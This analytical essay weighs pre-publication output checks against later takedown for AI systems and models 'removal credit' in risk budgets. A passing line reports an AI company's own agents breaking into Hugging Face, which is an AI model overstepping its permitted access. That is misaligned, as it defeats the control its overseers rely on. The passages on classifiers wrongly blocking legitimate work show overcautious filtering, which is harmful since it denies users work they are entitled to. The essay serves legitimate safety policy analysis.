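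Suppose the company finds 80 percent of its harmful outputs (d = 0.8) and removes each a day after posting. Suppose also that each removal prevents 29 percent of that output's harm (h = 0.29), the figure Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives for #climatescam posts after that delay. Takedown would then prevent 0.8 × 0.29, or about 23 percent, of the total harm, so any check before publication that catches more than 23 percent would do better by itself.

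The next table tries other assumptions about takedown, with the same #climatescam values.

| Takedown | Harm left without a gate | With a gate that catches 50% | With a gate that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| After a day, 80% found | 77% | 38% | 3.8% |
| After an hour, 80% found | 62% | 31% | 3.1% |
| After a day, 20% found | 94% | 47% | 4.7% |
| After a day, 80% found, all copies escape | 92% | 46% | 4.6% |

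A check before publication that catches half of the harm prevents more than any kind of takedown in the table. Even instant removal of the 80 percent that the company finds would prevent only 60 percent of the harm by this formula, because the formula counts the original post. Takedown adds more when the check is weak. Removal after an hour prevents an extra 19 percentage points of the original harm when the check catches half, and about two points when it catches 95 percent.

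The formula treats the outputs a gate misses as typical, but they may not be. A reply that gets past a classifier because it looks innocent may get past moderators too, so the company would find fewer of these and the two measures together would prevent less than the table suggests. On the other hand, the victims of a false accusation are the people best placed to spot it. Feld recognised at once that the accusation was false, which no classifier could tell from the text. Takedown works better if most of the gate's misses are false accusations like this one.

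The shares should also measure harm rather than count outputs. If a popular account reposts one accusation in a hundred and that one does most of the damage, a company that finds only that one has found most of the harm. People complain more about posts that are spreading, so d could be fairly high even if nobody reports most bad replies. Complaints can't help the gate in this way, because it has to screen every reply before anyone knows which will spread.

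The comparison depends mostly on g, the share of a given type of harmful output that the filter catches. A good modern filter should easily catch more than 23 percent of sexual images or open praise of Hitler. Nobody has published a figure for false statements about private people. A filter that looks only for hateful or sexual content might catch almost none of them, in which case even slow takedown would prevent more harm than checking before publication.

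### What the wrongful blocks cost

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A check before publication that catches 95 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless ones would block 95 harmful outputs and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 50 blocked outputs would be harmful, even though both error rates sound low, because the system produces so many more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

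If only ten of the million outputs were harmful, the gate would still block about 5,000 harmless ones but stop only nine or ten harmful ones. A gate therefore makes the most sense where harmful outputs are common or very damaging. A second check can reduce the number of harmless outputs blocked. If, in the original example, a slower model reviews everything the gate flags, clears 90 percent of the harmless outputs and wrongly releases 5 percent of the harmful ones, the system would block about 90 harmful outputs and 500 harmless ones.

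The harm done by 5,000 wrongful blocks depends on which replies are blocked. Most people who can't get a joke or a recipe will ask again. The harm is more serious if the blocks fall mainly on questions about crime, religion or politicians, and those are the replies a gate for false accusations would block. For example, a reader asking about a mayor's real conviction for fraud might get no answer.

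Howard and Kira write about platforms and human speech, but the tests they describe are also useful for judging checks before publication. Under human rights law, a restriction on speech should be the least intrusive way to achieve its aim, and it should do more good than harm. They imagine a platform that bans all discussion of elections to stop election misinformation. The ban would work but fail both tests. An AI system that refused to discuss any crime by a private person would have a similar fault. Holding back only accusations that lack a source would come much closer to passing.

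Blocking AI output affects the people using it, even though it may seem less serious than deleting a person's post because a chatbot has no right to free speech of its own. The person who asked a chatbot a question loses information, and someone who uses AI to make a satirical video loses a way to express an opinion.

A check before publication can also be harder to contest than a takedown. The author of a wrongly deleted post knows what it said, but a chatbot user never sees a withheld answer and may not know that a filter was involved. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make visible a set of Fable 5 safeguards that restricted work on advanced language models. It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

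### Waiting for complaints or checking first

Some harms can be recognised only after publication. OpenAI says in the Sora 2 card that some kinds of misuse can't be judged without additional context, so it also relies on user reports and human review. A video of a man falling off a ladder may be a harmless joke until somebody posts it under the name of a worker who died that way. A company that waits until after publication to judge an output can learn who it depicts, how people understand it and whether anyone objects.

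Waiting also avoids most of the wrongful blocks. The company looks only at outputs that someone has noticed, perhaps a few hundred in a million, so it can examine each one carefully. Takedown makes mistakes too, especially when a legal deadline pushes platforms to remove first and check later, but a platform can restore a post. Truong and colleagues write that faster removal can reduce spread but may also catch more legitimate content. This tradeoff applies even more strongly to a check before publication, which has to be made within seconds.

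A check before publication also depends on how well its designers anticipate harmful outputs. When Grok began to talk about South African politics in reply to questions about baseball, a filter for slurs might have let many of those replies through. Users noticed the pattern because it was so strange. For its newer image system, OpenAI says it has studied how harms occur in actual use and expanded its monitoring of finished outputs, so the outputs that get through can help improve the filter.

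The argument for gating is simpler. If nobody sees an output, nobody believes it, screenshots it or quotes it in a news story, and the company has no readers to find and correct. The company could have held the accusation against Feld at 9:01 and released it later if it turned out to be true, but it could not recall the accusation once it had reached the parents' group. The argument is even stronger for private chats, where takedown can prevent almost nothing.

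That asymmetry is a good reason to check outputs before publication when the harm is severe and software can detect it, as with sexual images of real people. It is a weaker reason when software can't tell true claims from false ones and the subject is a public figure. For claims about a senator's voting record, for example, publishing answers and quickly correcting errors in public may do less damage than withholding thousands of answers. Accusations against private people fall between these cases, and a narrow check that requires a source seems worthwhile for them, along with fast removal of any it misses.

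### The experiment nobody has run

No study has compared gating and takedown on the same outputs. The figures for g come from companies' tests of weapons questions, videos and pictures, while those for h come from models and measurements of human-written posts. Combining them in one formula shows which assumptions matter, but not how a real chatbot would perform.

A direct experiment would randomly assign harmful outputs either to a check before publication or to publication followed by removal. Truong and colleagues point out that experimenting with harmful or illegal content would be ethically impermissible. With accusations like the one against Feld, researchers would have to let some people be defamed to measure how far the defamation spread.

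A company could largely compare checking before publication with deletion by using outputs it has already published. It could run its current filter over last year's outputs, including those it deleted, and record which ones the filter would have blocked. With hourly view counts and removal times for the same outputs, it could then estimate how many views the filter would have prevented and how many deletion prevented. Independent reviewers would have to label a random sample of the outputs that were not deleted, since harmful ones that nobody reported would otherwise count as harmless.

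Parts of this are already routine. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on real traffic to see how much it would flag before relying on it. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that its production safeguards would have stopped its own AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026. Nobody has published a test of this kind for false accusations. Such a test would also have to count the true statements that the gate would have blocked.

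## How far fast removal should count in a deployment risk budget

Every check before publication misses some harmful outputs, so a developer has to decide how many it can accept. One way is to set a deployment risk budget, the amount of expected harm it will accept from a system over a set period. A developer that plans to delete bad outputs quickly may subtract some of their harm before comparing the total with the budget. The share it subtracts is the removal credit. If the credit is too high, the developer can appear to stay within its budget while doing many times more harm than it meant to accept.

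### Where risk budgets come from

Software engineers have budgeted for failure for years, and Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the company does it. Product managers set a target for each service, such as answering 99.99 percent of requests correctly. A service that gets 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet that target. These allowed failures are its error budget. Engineers can release new versions until they use up the budget, and then releases stop while they work on testing and reliability.

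A failed request stays in the count even if someone fixes the cause a minute later, so fast repair helps only by preventing further failures. Google also counts network outages against the budget, even though the product team didn't cause them. An AI developer following the same rule would count the screenshot of Feld's accusation in the parents' group against its budget, even though a user took it.

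Safety engineers usually divide risks into three regions, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, a requirement that error budgets lack. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out the three regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations and later applied them to other industries, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

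Under this rule, a company must prevent more harm if it can do so cheaply, even when it is already below the upper limit. A chatbot company that could afford to hold back unsourced accusations would have to do so, even if deleting them later would keep the total within budget.

### What AI developers count as safeguards

AI developers have published thresholds for much larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), meant to satisfy Californian and European law, has a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers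 catastrophic risks.

A developer can't use these thresholds to decide how many people its chatbot may falsely accuse. But the documents show how the companies treat safeguards that work after release. None of the companies includes deleting published outputs in its lists of safeguards. The table gives the closest wording.

| Document | Closest wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | "detection and enforcement within an acceptable time frame" | Catching people who misuse a model before they do too much harm |
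| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | "mitigate and contain incidents" | The work of incident response teams |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | "account moderation, jailbreak detection and patching" | Stopping misuse and closing ways around the safeguards |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | "quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations" | Preventing help with chemical and biological weapons |

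The companies give credit for speed, but mostly for stopping a user or fixing a system. Containing an incident could include deleting outputs, though OpenAI doesn't mention that in its section on incidents.

The *Preparedness Framework* is the oldest of the four, but OpenAI still applied it in September 2026, when it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version is coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a summary from November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

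In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires these signatories to define which risks are acceptable, assess each model before it goes on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards. The law firm BCLP gives filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages as examples of suitable safeguards.

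CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk under the code but have to set it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a launch. The same rule would make sense for removal credits. Otherwise, a company whose new model makes too many false accusations could assume that it will delete them faster.

### The calculation

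With a removal credit, the expected harm over a given period is

expected harm = outputs × rate of harmful outputs × average harm × (1 − removal credit).

The rate includes only harmful outputs that get past any check before publication. Average harm is how much harm one of these outputs would do, on average, if nobody deleted it. If the budget and number of outputs are fixed, a credit for fast removal raises the allowed rate of harmful outputs by a factor of 1/(1 − credit).

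Suppose a chatbot posts four million replies a week, and the company will accept as much weekly harm as 40 undeleted false accusations would cause. If it gives no credit for removal, it can allow 40 false accusations a week, or one in every 100,000 replies. The next table shows the effect of higher credits if removal actually prevents 23 percent of the harm, the earlier estimate for a company that finds 80 percent of its harmful outputs and removes each after a day.

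| Credit the company assumes | Accusations it allows per week | Actual harm, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0.8 |
| 23% | 52 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 80 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 800 | 15.4 |

If a company correctly credits fast removal with a 23 percent reduction in harm, it can let the rate of harmful outputs rise by a factor of only 1.3. If it wrongly assumes a 95 percent reduction, it lets the rate rise by a factor of 20, and the resulting harm is about 15 times what its risk budget allows.

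Small errors in the credit matter most when it is high. Raising it from zero to 5 percent allows two more accusations a week, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent allows another 400. A company that claims a high credit therefore needs much more precise evidence than one that claims little.

The credit also can't exceed the share of harmful outputs that the company finds, weighted by the harm each would do. A company that finds 80 percent can't earn more than 80 percent credit, even if it removes each output instantly and no copies survive. If removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of engagement, as it did on Facebook, the same company would earn 19 to 24 percent.

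In the calculation, repairing the chatbot lowers the rate of harmful outputs, while deletion lowers the harm each one does. A company counts the same benefit twice if it uses its fast repairs to justify both a lower expected rate and a higher removal credit.

### Different harms need different credits

Deletion can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet, so how much fast removal should count depends on how quickly an output does its damage. OpenAI makes a related distinction when it chooses which severe risks to track, requiring among other things that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or no feasible measure could put it right. Cleaning up afterwards can do little about such harms.

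Dangerous instructions are the clearest case where fast removal should earn little credit, because one reader may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a chatbot publicly posts a working method for making a poison gas, and 18,000 people read it before the company deletes it, instead of the 36,000 who would have read it otherwise. If one reader in 10,000 would use the method, the chance that at least one such person sees it is 83 percent with deletion and 97 percent without. Deletion halves the audience but reduces this risk by only about 14 percent. Once somebody has posted a copy that the company can't remove, deletion should earn almost no credit.

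Fast removal should also get almost no credit for hoaxes that move markets. If a chatbot falsely announces that a bank has failed, traders may sell its shares within minutes. Deleting the post half an hour later doesn't undo those sales, and people who sold at the bottom keep their losses even if a correction brings the price back up.

Fast removal should earn partial credit for defamation and hateful posts, because new readers keep arriving for hours or days. For public posts that spread like the ones under #climatescam, 23 percent is a reasonable starting point, but the credit should be lower if many people take screenshots. It could be higher if the readers who matter most arrive late, such as an employer who looks up Feld's name a month later. If the chatbot made the accusation to that employer in a private chat, the credit would be zero.

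Intimate images can justify a much higher credit because each new viewing adds harm, sometimes for years. If a picture would do its harm evenly over two years and the company removes the original after two weeks, the removal prevents 98 percent of the original's harm. If half of all viewing happens on copies the company never finds, the figure falls to 49 percent. If the company also misses 20 percent of such pictures entirely, the credit falls to 39 percent. In this invented example, finding copies matters far more than removing the original a few days sooner.

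Google already cites the "lower velocity of harm" from manipulation as one reason not to require very costly protection against model theft. A removal credit would also take the speed of harm into account, but Google's reasoning doesn't justify one.

A company should keep a separate risk budget for each type of harm. If it averaged the credit for fast removal across all types, good performance on intimate images could allow a larger number of dangerous instructions, where deletion hardly helps.

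### When a few outputs get most of the views

Even within one type of harm, an average can be badly wrong. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 false accusations in a year. Without deletion, 990 would have received 50 views each and the other ten 50,000 each. The company deletes the obscure ones early, preventing 90 percent of their views, but deletes the popular ones late, preventing only 10 percent.

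Across the 1,000 accusations, deletion prevented an average of 89 percent of each one's views. But the ten popular accusations account for 91 percent of all the views, so deletion prevented only 17 percent of the total. The 17 percent figure belongs in the budget, provided that views are a fair measure of harm. If the company had ignored the 990 obscure accusations and prevented 90 percent of the views of the other ten, it would have prevented 82 percent of the total.

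This also makes the credit hard to estimate from past deletions. If one accusation in 100 becomes popular, a review of 100 deletions has a 37 percent chance of including no popular ones. The company would then conclude that deletion works very well, because it had looked only at replies that hardly anyone would have read.

But views aren't always a fair measure, because a few readers who know the victim can matter more than many strangers. Reviewers could at least record whether an accusation names a private person and whether it appeared where people who know them would see it.

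### When one fault produces many bad outputs

The calculation gives the same expected harm whether 2,000 bad outputs are spread over a year or arrive in one day. Google warns that, in its own budgeting, a low, steady rate of errors and an occasional complete outage can produce the same count but have very different effects.

How quickly a company can delete bad replies depends partly on how many reviewers it has. Suppose its reviewers can check and delete 20 replies an hour. If the company's AI produces 40 bad replies a week, they could remove each one within about an hour. If a faulty update produces 2,000 in an hour, the last one would stay up for about 100 hours and the average one for about 50. With the #climatescam values, the harm reduction for each deleted reply would fall from 47 percent to an average of about 27 percent.

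A burst is easier to notice, though, and its outputs may be similar enough for software to find and delete them together. Grok's antisemitic replies were so conspicuous that xAI started looking for a cause the same morning, but it didn't pause the chatbot until that evening. A company that relies on clearing up a burst quickly should practise doing so and decide in advance who can switch the system off.

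A budget for the whole year can also hide how bad one fault could be. The $1 billion threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to a single incident, which avoids this problem for very large harms. A chatbot company could similarly set a limit on total harm for each quarter and a lower limit on the harm from any single fault. If a fault could exceed the lower limit before anyone noticed it, the company would have to release the update more slowly or add a check before publication.

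Some faults justify stopping the service altogether. Google's example is an address book app that shows one user's private contacts to another. The company would take the app down while engineers found the cause, even if only a few users were affected, but would keep it running if it failed to show some profile pictures.

### Learning from deployment

Some developers and commentators argue that releasing a system and fixing its faults quickly is a good way to make it safe. OpenAI (2023) said that deploying its systems gradually had helped it improve their safety systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale.

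Fixing an obvious fault quickly limits the damage. Suppose an update makes one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies hateful, and the chatbot posts 26,000 replies an hour. It will post 416 hateful replies if the company takes 16 hours to stop it, but 52 if the company takes two hours. That is a reduction of almost 90 percent, even if no replies are deleted.

The same argument is much weaker for a rare fault. If the chatbot falsely accuses 40 people a week and one in 20 of them complains, the company gets two complaints a week about different people in different words. An employee could delete both replies every week without realising that they share a cause.

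Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove its published outputs. The argument in ailabwatch works best when a small incident gives warning of a larger one. It doesn't help when the first incident is severe, or when people can download the model and keep running it.

Deployment can also reveal faults that tests miss, but this benefit has limits too. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault at least once when it occurs once in 100,000 replies, a company needs about 300,000 replies. The live chatbot would post that many in half a day, far more than a team could check by hand before launch. But the company could run the new version on 300,000 old questions without publishing the answers, then use software to find accusations that lack a source. That would reveal many of the same faults before they harmed anyone. Only a public release shows how users will provoke the system next or which replies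 they will spread.

OpenAI accepts a related limit for severe risks. It calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new deployments may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. For example, nobody should have to wait for an attack to learn that a chatbot gives out recipes for poison gas.

Detecting faults quickly also takes computation. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computation, while Anthropic's latest weapons classifier adds about 1 percent. The two systems do different jobs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that monitoring a system after release takes less computation than checking its outputs first.

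### The case against planning on removal

One objection is that a plan to delete bad outputs gives developers an excuse for weak testing. Google's experience with error budgets partly supports this. Google writes that product developers can take more risks when the budget is large, and that they push for more testing when it is nearly gone. An inflated removal credit makes the budget look larger than it is, so developers push for more testing too late, even if nobody decides to neglect it.

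The objection is weaker against a credit that the company has measured carefully. Testing matters almost as much as before with a credit of 23 percent, but with a credit of 95 percent the company could skip a lot of testing and still appear to be within its budget.

Google adds that the system works only if its reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. AI developers differ on this. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above its acceptable level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published reports on the risk left after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Outsiders can challenge these reports, but the reports don't automatically stop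 a release the way a spent error budget is supposed to.

The other objection is that the first victims suffer the harm while other people benefit from what the company learns. The company uses the accusation against Feld to improve the chatbot for later users, but she gets nothing unless the company offers compensation or she wins a lawsuit. She may never have used the chatbot. A removal credit makes this easier to overlook, since it reduces the budgeted total without repairing the harm she has already suffered.

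Refusing to count deletion wouldn't compensate Feld either. It would be better for the company to set money aside for the people its chatbot harms and pay them without a court case. It would then have a reason to estimate the credit for deletion honestly, because it would pay for the actual harm whatever it had assumed. Payment couldn't fully restore Feld's reputation, and people might invent claims to get it, so someone would have to check each one. But 40 false accusations a week is few enough to investigate individually.

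### What a developer would need to measure

A developer that claims credit for fast removal needs to justify it with data on its own outputs. Figures for Twitter hashtags or Facebook news pages are a useful check, but the developer's chatbot may reach different people, and the developer's moderators may work faster or slower.

| Measurement | How to get it | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Record when each harmful output appeared and when someone first noticed it | Starting the clock at the complaint |
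| Views before removal | Save hourly view counts and compare them with similar outputs that stayed up | Averaging over outputs instead of adding up the views |
| Surviving copies | Search for the wording and for screenshots after a day, a week and a month | Treating copies in private groups as if they didn't exist |
| Recurrence | Ask the same question again in different words, and repeat this after every update | Testing only the original wording |

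Companies could easily get detection time wrong. OpenAI lists the time it takes to patch a "new known jailbreak" as one possible test of its monitoring. A jailbreak is a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Like a legal deadline that runs from a complaint, this measure ignores the time before the company learns of the trick, so a jailbreak that had already circulated for a month could still look like a success if the company then patched it quickly.

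Detection time also covers only the outputs that someone finds. To estimate how many harmful outputs it misses, the company has to check outputs that nobody reported. Software could select replies that link a named person to a crime, and people could then check a random sample of those. This would be more efficient than sampling all replies at random, since 100,000 replies might contain only one false accusation. People should also check a smaller sample of the replies the software didn't select, in case it misses accusations with unusual wording.

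The company can't directly count copies in private groups. It could ask victims where else they have seen the claim, though they won't know about every copy. It should then calculate the credit for fast removal under several assumptions about how much of the viewing it can't observe, and use one of the lower results.

Each recurrence counts as a new harmful output, so it adds to the rate and doesn't change the credit for the first deletion. If the chatbot accuses Feld again every week for a year, the company can't treat 52 fast deletions as a good record, because it has failed to repair a fault it knew about.

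The company has to start keeping these records before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it. A company that deletes a reply should therefore keep a private copy with its view counts and removal time, or it will lose the evidence of whether the deletion worked.

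A new system has no record of how much harm its removals prevent, so the company has to estimate how much credit to give them. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that some models had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, it treated them as if they had. A company could be similarly cautious about deletion by giving it zero credit at launch, then raising the credit once it had measured how much harm its removals prevent.
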